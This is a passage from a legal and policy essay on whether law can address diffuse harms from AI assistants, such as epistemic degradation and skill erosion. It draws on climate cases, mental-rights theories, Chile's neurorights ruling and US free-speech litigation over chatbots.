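The government also argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The court answered that every country must do "its part", since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It added that "no reduction is negligible" when the world can emit only a limited amount more.

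The court still had to decide how large the cut should be. In 2007 the UN's climate panel had reported that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020, and governments had endorsed that range at successive conferences. The court ordered a cut of 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and let the government decide how to achieve it. The government was relying on an EU-wide goal of 20 per cent, so the two sides were arguing over five percentage points, a difference that anyone could check. Dutch emissions in 2020 were roughly at the required level, partly because of the pandemic.

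Foundations like Urgenda can't use the Dutch rule at the European Court of Human Rights, which doesn't accept lawsuits brought purely in the public interest. An applicant there normally has to be a victim. The applicants in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) faced this obstacle. They were four older women and an association with more than 2,000 female members, whose average age was 73. They argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves are especially dangerous for women of their age. The Swiss courts had refused to consider the substance of their case.

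Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so a broad definition of "victim" would let practically anyone in Europe sue over government policy, but a strict one could leave people without a court to turn to, however badly their government failed. The Strasbourg court kept a strict test for individuals and created a separate one for associations.

An individual must show that climate change exposes her to especially intense effects and that she urgently needs individual protection. The four women did not meet this test. The court accepted that heatwaves had affected the quality of life of three of them, but none had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

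An association must be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. The Swiss association met all three conditions. It did not have to show that any of its members would have passed the test for individuals, so it could win with a complaint that its members could not have brought individually.

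The court then held that Article 8 includes a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on "life, health, well-being and quality of life". Switzerland had violated this right, partly because it had never worked out a national limit on its emissions. The court voted 16 to one on Article 8, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024). Two months later both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

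These cases partly achieve what Smuha wanted. In 2021 she mentioned Urgenda but thought that similar claims would usually still need proof of individual harm. The ruling against Switzerland relaxed that requirement for associations. The Strasbourg court treated the breadth of the grievance as a reason to let an association speak for everyone affected, whereas Justice Scalia in *Lujan* had treated breadth as a reason to leave a grievance to elected politicians.

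Even so, the judges did not recognise an interest belonging to society itself. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Climate change* (2024) notes that the Convention contains no right to a healthy environment as such. In the Swiss case the court refused to consider any "abstract complaint about a general deterioration of the living conditions of people". It still protected the health and well-being of particular women, but it set a new rule on who could represent them.

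Suppose Karin, the hotel manager in Bremen, joined 2,000 other people whose practical judgement had declined, and their association sued Germany for failing to regulate AI assistants. After losing in the German courts, it might easily meet the first two conditions in Strasbourg. It would then have to show that assistants seriously threaten its members' health or well-being. The Swiss association had decades of research on heat deaths and a treaty in which Switzerland had promised to act, but Karin's association would have no comparable research or treaty. The court also tied its new rule closely to climate change, so judges would first have to decide whether to extend it. An association that complained about the state of public knowledge would have an even weaker case, because its complaint would be very close to the abstract kind the court ruled out.

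### Measuring a harm that has no unit

The Dutch judges could set a limit because emissions from different sources can be measured in tonnes and added together, but public knowledge has no such unit. Smuha acknowledges this difficulty but argues that even an abstract interest has parts that someone can assess. Her example is the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, which uses surveys of the public and of legal experts to score countries on matters such as corruption, open government and the courts.

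A well-known weakness of indices is that the result depends on how much each part counts. In an invented index of public knowledge with two parts, the share of people who recognise a false health claim rises from 60 to 66 per cent, while the share who check a second source before acting falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If the parts count equally, the index drops from 55 to 53. If recognising false claims counts double, as a company accused of damaging public knowledge would argue it should, the index rises from 56.7 to 57.3.

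But environmental law also protects things that have no single unit of measurement, such as the health of a river. Under the EU's water directive of 2000, authorities compare a river's fish, insects and plants with those of a nearly undisturbed river, and put each into one of five classes. The lowest class determines the river's ecological status, so they do not have to weigh fish against insects. In a 2015 case about deepening the river Weser in Germany, the Court of Justice ruled that governments must normally refuse a project that would lower the class of even one of these elements.

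A monitoring body for AI could likewise keep its measures separate and treat a marked fall in any of them as a warning. The table gives one possible measure for each of the four diffuse harms.

| Harm | Possible yearly measure | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic degradation | Share of people who can find the right dose of a common medicine within ten minutes | Whether assistants, websites or something else caused a change |
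| Gradual manipulation | How far users' choices move when a company changes an assistant's wording | Whether users would object if they knew |
| Skill erosion | Test results of trainees and experienced staff working without AI | Whether anyone still needs the skill |
| Aggregate disempowerment | Share of automated refusals that a member of staff reversed | Whether a low share means good software or powerless staff |

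The first and third need only a large enough sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 51 to 49 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the body would have to test about 9,800 people in each of two years. Karin could not do this, but a statistics office could do it routinely. The second and fourth need data that companies and public bodies hold. The Environment Agency gets its readings because EU law obliges governments to report them, and a body that relied on voluntary reporting would learn much less.

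A decline in public knowledge would not by itself show that AI had caused it. For air pollution, research links levels of particle exposure to numbers of deaths. A monitoring body would need similar evidence for AI, such as a comparison of trades or regions that adopted assistants early with those that adopted them late. Smuha warns that many societal harms are not unique to AI, which is a reason for the body to measure public knowledge as a whole first and look for causes afterwards.

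A baseline is harder to choose for public knowledge than for a river, which can usually be compared with a nearly undisturbed stream somewhere. No society has ever had undisturbed public knowledge, so the body would have to choose a year. If it chose 2027, it would count whatever AI assistants had already done by then as normal. For general skills, it could use an earlier baseline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tested adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, when few of those adults had used a chatbot much. But the OECD runs these tests only about once a decade, and they don't cover job-specific skills, such as a surveyor's ability to write a report.

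### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents already provide some monitoring. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It then examined the 1,901 that could be matched to companies' filings with the US financial regulator. Of these, 796 were system failures, such as errors or security flaws. Only 65 concerned damage to the information ecosystem, meaning the sources people rely on for news and facts, and 40 concerned the concentration of power, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the matched incidents.

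The share is probably small because the databases are bad at finding such harm, though the harm may also be rare. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and they depend on the press to report it. One incident in the study is a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. The change damaged public knowledge, but it had a date, an identifiable company and victims who could count their lost readers. The father who stopped checking medical advice and the trainee surveyor would never appear in such a database, because journalists don't report that someone stopped checking advice or failed to learn something.

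The matched incidents also leave out companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, so the 5.5 per cent is weak evidence about AI as a whole. Still, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies' filings to investors omitted the relevant type of risk for a third of the system failures, but for all 65 of the information harms and 38 of the 40 cases of concentrated power. Their explanation is that harms without a claimant cost the company nothing that investors need to know about. They suggest that public authorities could change this by imposing fines.

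The AI Act will add another source, because providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, and Pi and Proctor point out that reporting by itself gives affected people no remedy. The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers little slow harm. It includes death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider would have to report that its system had poisoned a river, but the definition does not list damage to public knowledge.

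## The view that rights over one's own mind and access to knowledge should be extended

Smuha's proposal would create an interest held by society. Some lawyers and philosophers would instead strengthen each person's existing rights over her own mind and over what she can find out. This would help someone like Karin, who could complain about the interference itself without first proving an illness or a financial loss.

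However, human rights treaties bind governments, not companies. If a company has tampered with someone's thinking, she normally has to argue that her government failed to protect her, as the Swiss women did over climate change.

### Freedom of thought

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, both protect "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Freedom of thought is a separate right from the other two, and it covers political and scientific thinking as well as religious.

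The right to freedom of thought is also absolute. A government can restrict speech to protect public safety or other people's rights, but it can never justify interfering with thought on those grounds. Article 9 allows limits only on how people manifest a religion or belief, and the Covenant forbids governments to suspend freedom of thought even in an emergency. One reason is that a private thought injures nobody, so there is no harm to weigh against the right. Another is the history that was recent at the time. Benziger (2024), in *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, quotes the French politician Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who wanted the Convention to rule out police methods that "rob the suspected or accused person of control of his intellectual faculties".

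Yet courts have hardly used the right. Benziger found only one case under the Convention that seemed to settle what counts as a thought. Finnish authorities had refused to let a couple give their daughter a name that translates as "The One and Only Marjaana". In 1997 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Strasbourg court, accepted that the parents' wish was a thought but dismissed their claim, partly because they could still call her that at home.

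Judges usually have a more specific right available than freedom of thought. When atheist parents in Sweden complained in the 1980s that religious instruction would draw their child into a Christian way of thinking, the Commission considered only freedom of religion. The UN's Human Rights Committee has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then seen no need to consider freedom of thought, according to Shaheed's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (2021). Freedom of thought is also harder to apply because no treaty defines "thought".

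The right's absolute character probably also discourages judges from applying it. *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies* (2022), a paper on online games, explains that a game that interferes with children's freedom of thought violates the right however well its maker follows data protection rules. A judge who found that an ordinary advertisement interfered with thought would have to rule against it without considering the advertiser's interests. The easiest way to avoid this is to define interference very narrowly. Even then, Caroline Roberts, who has studied the Strasbourg court's decisions on indoctrination and coercive psychiatric treatment, concludes that the right's protection is not fully absolute in practice.

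Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion, tried to define when influence violates the right. Coercion and altering someone's brain without consent can violate it, but persuasion normally doesn't, as the Covenant's drafters said. Manipulation is harder to classify, and Shaheed suggests asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the party exerting it had much more power, and whether any harm followed. Some commentators he cites think a violation doesn't require harm, though harm makes it worse.

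These questions fit the companion app user's case better than most of the law discussed so far. She agreed to chat, but not to a design that made it hard to stop. She could not see that the company had tuned how the app replied when she said goodbye, and she might not have to show what she lost by quitting her choir. But Shaheed's report doesn't bind any court, and no court has yet applied his questions to an app like hers.

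Two related rights offer a little more protection. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects everyone's "mental integrity". Some scholars take this to forbid significant interference with a person's mind without consent, but Shaheed noted in 2021 that the courts had not yet ruled on this. The right to receive information mainly stops governments from withholding it. In a case from Kyrgyzstan, the Human Rights Committee supported a man whose government had refused to give him statistics on the death penalty. The father looking up a dose of fever medicine has a different problem, because most of the dozen pages he found were bad.

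### Cognitive liberty, mental self-determination and epistemic rights

The American legal scholar Nita Farahany argued for "cognitive liberty" in a 2023 book. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) summarises it as a right to mental self-determination and to protection against the manipulation of thought. Farahany would establish this right largely by updating existing ones, for instance by reading privacy to include mental privacy. Cognitive liberty also includes the freedom to alter one's own mind with technology, and the trainee surveyor who let software write his reports was arguably exercising it. This makes the right difficult to use against skill erosion.

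Shaheed reports that Farahany also reads "thought" narrowly, limiting it to thinking with substantive content and leaving out emotions, inclinations and preferences. On that reading, an assistant that slowly changed a user's preferences would not infringe the absolute right, and the user would have to rely on the weaker parts of cognitive liberty.

The German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the law punishes almost any deliberate blow to the head but protects the mind only in some respects. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) explain in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* that the argument rests on an analogy with medicine. A surgeon who operates without consent violates the patient's bodily integrity even if the operation succeeds, so the law should also recognise a right against certain kinds of interference with the mind. Bublitz and Merkel call their version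 a right to mental self-determination, and they want a new criminal offence for severe violations.

Bublitz's definition of the right to mental self-determination, which *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* quotes, includes a claim that others must not interfere by "factually altering minds". Taken literally, this is too broad, because it would cover a lecture that changes a listener's mind. Bublitz and Merkel avoid the problem by treating influences that bypass a person's control, such as a drug in her drink, more strictly than arguments she can consider and reject. A chatbot influences her through words she can consider, so most of its influence would be treated leniently unless she can show that the words worked in a way she could not control.

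In *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, the British philosopher Lani Watson (2018) defines epistemic rights as rights to goods such as information, knowledge, understanding and truth. After a diabetes test, for example, a patient has a claim to know her blood-sugar level, and her doctor has a duty to tell her and not to misinform her. She may also waive this claim. Watson argues that people in democracies have a similar, more general claim against large media companies, and that British newspapers violated it with their coverage of immigration before the 2016 referendum on EU membership.

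This right would help the father more than the other two, because it imposes a duty to supply something. But Watson limits it to media companies with large audiences, and it is unclear whether an AI developer or the owner of a small website would owe the same duty. Her other main example, Purdue Pharma, also involves deliberate deception, whereas perhaps nobody meant to mislead the father. Watson's *With the intent to defraud or mislead* recounts that the company told doctors the risk of addiction to its painkiller OxyContin was under 1 per cent, and that its executives later admitted an intent to mislead.

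### Chile's brain-data case

Chile has gone furthest in putting a new mental right into law. The senators who proposed a constitutional amendment in 2020 wanted five "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy and free will. According to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, legislators struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and the final text was much more modest. It requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and legislation to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment passed in 2021 with no votes against it.

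One of those senators, Guido Girardi, then bought a headset called Insight from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The headset records electrical activity in the brain. His free licence did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. He brought a constitutional claim directly against the company, which Chilean law allows. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and never asked it to delete anything, and that it used only anonymised data for research.

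The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It held that scientific research on a customer's brain data requires specific consent for a stated purpose, and that accepting a product's terms does not give that consent. It found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy, ordered the company to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. Girardi had also relied on the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience, but the judges did not find that Emotiv had violated it, so the inner freedoms contributed little to the outcome of even the best-known case about a mental right.

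Belisario and colleagues don't think the amendment made much difference either. They argue that Chile's data protection law already let Girardi have his data deleted, and that a new threat to privacy doesn't require a new right, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, similarly urges lawyers to check what existing human rights cover before adding new ones. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, disagree because data protection law covers only data about an identifiable person, and brain recordings that may not identify anyone today could do so once the technology improves. That is a reasonable worry about future cases, but Emotiv had stored Girardi's recordings under his own account, so the amendment's critics are probably right that he could have won without it.

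The ruling also had less practical effect than its fame suggests. In 2024 the health authority decided that the headset fell outside its ordinary powers because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, which meant it was not a medical device. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* adds that a bill to implement the amendment was still before the lower house in April 2026, and that it remains unclear how the law treats scores and profiles that software infers from brain signals.

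Girardi's case involved a named claimant, one company and a file to delete, so it offers little guidance on diffuse harm. An AI assistant can also infer a user's mood without a headset, from what she types, and typed words are not obviously "brain activity". She would have to rely on the general protection of mental integrity, which Chile's constitution already contained before 2021.

### Epistemic subordination

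The most ambitious recent argument concerns what AI does to whole ways of knowing. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, an essay from August, argue that generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation. They think this one feature explains discriminatory output, threats to minority cultures and a narrower public debate. They describe how it arises in three steps:

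1. Developers train most models on text from the internet, where some languages and cultures dominate.
2. Training compresses that text into billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can trace an answer back to its source, and the default becomes irreversible.
3. Developers then "align" the model with human values, but this changes what the model says and not what it knows.

Abiri and Towfigh argue that three bodies of law fail to address diffuse harms from AI models. Anti-discrimination law applies to a specific practice that a court can strike down, such as a diploma requirement, and a model contains no such practice. Cultural, linguistic and religious rights let minorities run their own institutions, but a religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum also brings in secular Western assumptions. The school could choose its own library books, but a small community can't afford to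 train its own model. The law on free speech and media pluralism protects speakers and regulates editors, but Abiri and Towfigh think a model has no editor. They conclude that the law must regulate training itself, including data selection, alignment methods and model design.

The first step is broadly right, although the word "majority" is misleading. English dominates the training data, but only about one person in five speaks it. Swahili speakers are a majority in Tanzania, so laws that protect minorities would not help them against a model trained mostly on English.

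The evidence for a gap between languages also doesn't fully match the essay's account. The essay puts the best models' accuracy at about 70 per cent in English and 40 per cent in languages such as Swahili, but the study in its footnote reports 80.7 per cent in English, 57.0 in Yoruba and 58.6 in Wolof. That is still a large gap, but the study gave models the same exam questions in different languages, so it measured how well they answer in each language. A model could answer perfectly in Yoruba and still rely on the reasoning found in American textbooks.

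The second step does not follow, because a developer may be able to change a model's habits without being able to trace them to particular documents. Abiri and Towfigh describe several ways of doing so, such as connecting a general model to smaller ones trained on the knowledge of particular communities, or generating extra training data that reflects a particular culture. If these methods work, the default can be reversed, and a community could adapt an existing model for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that the essay gives as the cost of building one.

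The third step has a similar problem. Alignment often involves further training, which changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. Abiri and Towfigh's main example of the limits of alignment is Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after its developers had told it to generate diverse images. The failure of a crude instruction doesn't show that better alignment must fail too, and Abiri and Towfigh themselves recommend a method that trains models to represent the full range of people's values.

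Abiri and Towfigh's legal claims also vary in strength. American employment law lets a court treat an employer's whole decision process as a single practice if the claimant shows that its parts can't be separated. A rejected applicant could therefore challenge an employer's use of a model without finding the faulty parameter, if she had statistics showing that the model disadvantaged her group. But this doesn't help a pupil whose AI assistant explains her own religion to her as an outsider would. Their argument is stronger in her case because, although her school can refuse the assistant, nobody has to offer it a better one.

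A weaker and more useful argument remains. Developers' choices about data and alignment affect what millions of people consider normal, and hardly any law requires developers to consider minority ways of knowing when they make those choices. A regulator could address some of them after the original training, so the law need not control how every model is first built. The law would still have to specify which perspectives a model should represent and in what proportion, and the essay leaves that open.

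### A right for each person and a loss for everyone

The main objection to the whole rights-based approach is that individual rights may not cover a loss that people suffer together. A small calculation shows how much of that loss can be left uncovered.

Suppose 10,001 voters in a town must decide a factual question, such as whether a new dam would flood the lower streets. Each voter judges independently and has a 51 per cent chance of being right. On average about 5,100 will be right, with a typical variation of about 50 either way, so the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose everyone comes to rely on slightly unreliable assistants, and each voter's chance falls to 49 per cent. The majority will then be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

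Each voter now gets one fewer answer right in every fifty, but the town has gone from almost always right to almost always wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet described the underlying effect in 1785. The change would be less dramatic among real voters, who share sources and make the same mistakes, and few questions are so finely balanced. The example still isolates the legal problem, because nobody threatened or deceived the voters and all of them chose to use the assistants.

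| Right | What a voter would have to show | Could she use it here? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Coercion, alteration of her brain or manipulation | No, because ordinary influence doesn't count |
| Mental integrity | Significant interference without consent | No, because her own loss is tiny and she chose the assistant |
| Right to receive information | That someone, usually the state, withheld or blocked it | No, because nobody did |
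| Cognitive liberty | Loss of control over her own thinking | Probably not, because she remained free to stop |
| Mental self-determination | Illegitimate interference with her mind | Only on a reading so broad that it would also cover a lecture |
| Epistemic rights | Breach of a duty to provide knowledge or truth | Perhaps, if AI companies owe her that duty |

Individual rights can protect things that people share. Each voter has a right to a secret ballot, and that right also keeps the whole election fair. It works because an official who looks at someone's ballot violates that person's right, however little the one vote matters. In the town, by contrast, there may be no single answer from an assistant that violates anyone's right.

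One response is to let groups hold the right. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes a right protecting the ability of communities, as well as individuals, to determine how they come to know things. This could work for Yoruba speakers or a religious minority, who may have an association to speak for them and can compare their treatment with other people's. It works less well for a whole population, which has no outsiders to compare itself with and usually has only its government to represent it. Shaheed records a warning about giving governments that role, since a state that decides what conditions free thought requires may use that power for propaganda.

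European law on media pluralism comes closest to a right that protects the public's sources of knowledge as a whole. In a 2012 case that Abiri and Towfigh cite, the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires diverse programmes and not just formal access to the airwaves. The winning applicant was an Italian television company that had held a national licence for almost ten years without receiving any frequencies to broadcast on. The court relied partly on viewers' interest in diverse programmes, but the case arose from the company's own loss.

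Watson's claim to knowledge and truth is therefore the most promising for the voters, since it doesn't require that anyone invaded their minds. If legislators extended it to AI companies, they would have to specify how accurate an assistant must be and on which subjects. A company would then owe the same duty to every user, and a regulator could enforce it without waiting for a user to claim a right.

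## The view that some diffuse harms should stay outside the law

If AI companies owed the public a duty to tell the truth, someone would have to decide what is true, and in practice that would often be a regulator. Sceptics see this as one of several reasons to keep at least some diffuse harms outside the law. They can accept that the harms exist and still argue that some of these losses wrong nobody, and that legal remedies for others would do more harm than they prevent.

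### Losses that people choose

Someone who has used satellite navigation for ten years may be unable to cross her own city without it, but she would not think the manufacturer had wronged her. She wanted to save time, and she did. Feinberg's definition of harm, which requires a wrongful act, would exclude her loss. By the same reasoning, the trainee surveyor gave up one skill in exchange for five years of easier work. A user whose politics shift after a year of conversations with an assistant is in much the same position as someone whose views change after joining a book club.

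Earlier tools also did less damage than some people feared. In 1986 the American researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils.

Courts have often respected choices that turn out badly. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), an 18-year-old broke his neck diving into a shallow lake in a public park, where signs prohibited swimming. The House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann thought it unjust to close the lake's beaches to everyone who enjoyed them safely because a few people took an obvious risk. A sceptic could make the same objection to an order that made an AI assistant less helpful to 50 million users because some of them rely on it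 too much.

But the slow effects of an assistant are not obvious, unlike the danger of diving into shallow water. The common-law defence of consent requires that the claimant knew the nature and extent of the risk and agreed to bear it. When Karin, the hotel manager, agreed to use an assistant, she did not agree to become someone who can hardly choose between two quotes. Her satisfaction with the product proves little, since users tend to rate disempowering chats highly.

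Her ignorance undermines her consent only if the company knew, or should have known, more than she did. If nobody could have foreseen the decline in 2027, the company did nothing wrong by staying silent. If its own tests had revealed the decline, it could hardly rely on her consent. The consent argument therefore gets weaker as evidence of slow effects accumulates, and stronger again once companies clearly warn users.

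Even mandatory warnings can be challenged in court in the United States. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announces a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, to a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. American courts accept compulsory disclosures more readily if they are purely factual and uncontroversial, but a slow effect on people's thinking may remain controversial for years. Sceptics who hold both that informed users should bear their own losses and that the state may not make companies inform them leave users with very little protection.

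The argument from consent is weak when it is applied to children. A nine-year-old who lets a machine write all her essays is giving up a skill she has not yet developed and cannot yet value. Feinberg himself argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should not close off options before a child is old enough to choose among them.

Consent also can't justify harm to people who never used the product. A smoker can't consent for the barmaid who breathes his smoke, and Karin can't consent for her guests. This limits the argument considerably, because much epistemic degradation and aggregate disempowerment affects people who made no such choice. The argument is strongest against damages claims by informed adults and against bans meant to protect such adults from themselves.

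The comparison with earlier tools has another weakness. Someone who has forgotten long division can still tell when she needs a calculator, but an assistant that people consult about everything might weaken the judgement they need to decide how far to rely on it.

### Who decides what people should think

Suppose a company's AI assistant describes a planned road toll a little too favourably and moves support among its users from 49 to 51 per cent. A regulator that wants to fine the company must first decide what a fair description would have been. The regulator is also part of a state whose government may want the toll or may have promised to stop it.

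EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the similar example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Such rules are plausible. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, though companies could still sell other models to everyone else.

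A well-meaning government would also face the objection that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, even badly, and that a law shielding them from influence treats them as unable to weigh it.

The best reply is that a law can regulate methods without judging conclusions. A ban on secret payments for favourable wording applies whether the money comes from supporters of the toll or its opponents. A duty to measure and publish how far an assistant shifts opinion does not require anyone to decide which opinion is right. Some factual questions, such as the correct dose of a fever medicine, also have settled answers. So the objection is very strong against a general duty of truthfulness on contested subjects, but much weaker against rules on hidden techniques or medical errors.

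Leaving the matter outside the law also has a drawback, because companies would then decide how their assistants describe the toll. Sceptics can fairly answer that it is easier to change assistants than governments, though a user who can't detect the slant has no reason to switch. However, a bad law can impose the same mistake on every company at once, while a company's own mistake affects only its users.

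This argument weighs against any kind of legal protection, but most strongly against public enforcement, where officials choose which influences to pursue. A private claim for damages gives the government less control.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has also applied it to damages awards, so a company can invoke it against private claimants as well as regulators. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the amendment covers chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail unless they met the demanding test for incitement to violence.

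In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because research showed that the games correlated with aggression but did not prove that they caused it. A state would face the same demand for proof if it wanted to restrict an AI assistant's output for slowly damaging people's thinking. In 2012 the court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about winning a military medal, and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. That ruling would make a general public right to reliable information very hard to enforce.

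The main case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas in its output.

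*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the remark about speech plainly wrong, since speech consists of strung-together words. FIRE, a free-speech group, thinks the decision broke with how courts treated earlier media when they were new. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends protection as better than letting the government decide what AI may say. On the other side, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued that language models combine words by probability, without intending to communicate.

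Both camps mostly argue about the speaker, but Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, thinks the listener matters more. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights, but the people who wanted to read it could rely on their own. A chatbot's user would be in the same position, whether or not the machine is a speaker. This approach seems the soundest because it doesn't depend on how sophisticated AI models become.

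First Amendment protection needs a limit, or a company could escape almost any rule by attaching words to its product. Dobson Santiago therefore separates ideas, which the amendment covers, from functional design, which it doesn't. Goldman's blog rejects this distinction, arguing that nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. Dobson Santiago admits that the distinction is hardest to draw where it matters most. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the messages are the defect.

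The same difficulty affects the four diffuse harms to different degrees.

| Harm | What a law might restrict | Free-speech obstacle in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic degradation | Unreliable answers | Severe, because courts would have to judge content |
| Gradual manipulation | Notifications and rewards, or the wording of replies | Moderate for the first, severe for the second |
| Skill erosion | Doing a pupil's work for her | Uncertain, because the answer's viewpoint doesn't matter but the law still limits answers |
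| Aggregate disempowerment | Letting software refuse applications | Slight, because refusing someone a flat is mainly an act |

Even full coverage would not make companies immune. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in the same week as *Garcia*, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host had embezzled money. OpenAI won, partly because the host could not show that the company was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. But a defamation claim requires a named victim, so the father with the contradictory medical pages could not bring one.

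No appeals court reviewed *Garcia*. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), and the parties settled in January 2026. Columbia Journalism Review reported that July that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers a case that a judge allowed to continue in April, but the judge decided only that it need not wait for related state proceedings. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the speech defence is also in dispute in a suit over the Florida State University shooting.

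The closest rulings concern social media, and they are mixed. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that a court held that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision protecting content moderation had not settled whether platforms can be liable for design features. Meta expects that ruling to be overturned. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision Techdirt attacked as moral panic. A week later, MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported that a judge had blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental-consent rules but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account. Laws for children therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than laws for adults, but judges may still block them.

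This third argument limits both regulators and private claimants, though mainly in the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to receive information, but allows restrictions proportionate to a legitimate aim.

### What private lawyers do with vague rights

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to centrist Democrats, accepts that the law should deal with misuse of AI but opposes giving uninjured people new rights to sue. Goldberg and Hansen, who wrote its paper *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies and spent decades defending the tobacco industry. Some of their examples are good, but their interest in fewer lawsuits is a reason to check them.

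The best example for this view is Illinois's law on biometric data, which lets people claim at least $1,000 if a company collects their fingerprints without proper disclosure. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants need not show any further injury. The number of cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because 9,500 employees had scanned their fingerprints at work day after day.

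Much of that figure came from counting every scan separately. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count once. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees could claim $9.5 million, or $47.5 million at the higher rate for reckless violations. A legislature could therefore fix most of the problem by changing how violations are counted, without abolishing private claims.

Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. The first figure is for one claimant and the second is for a whole legal team. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, an $11.5 million fee would leave $23 million, enough to pay about 45,000 people $506 each.

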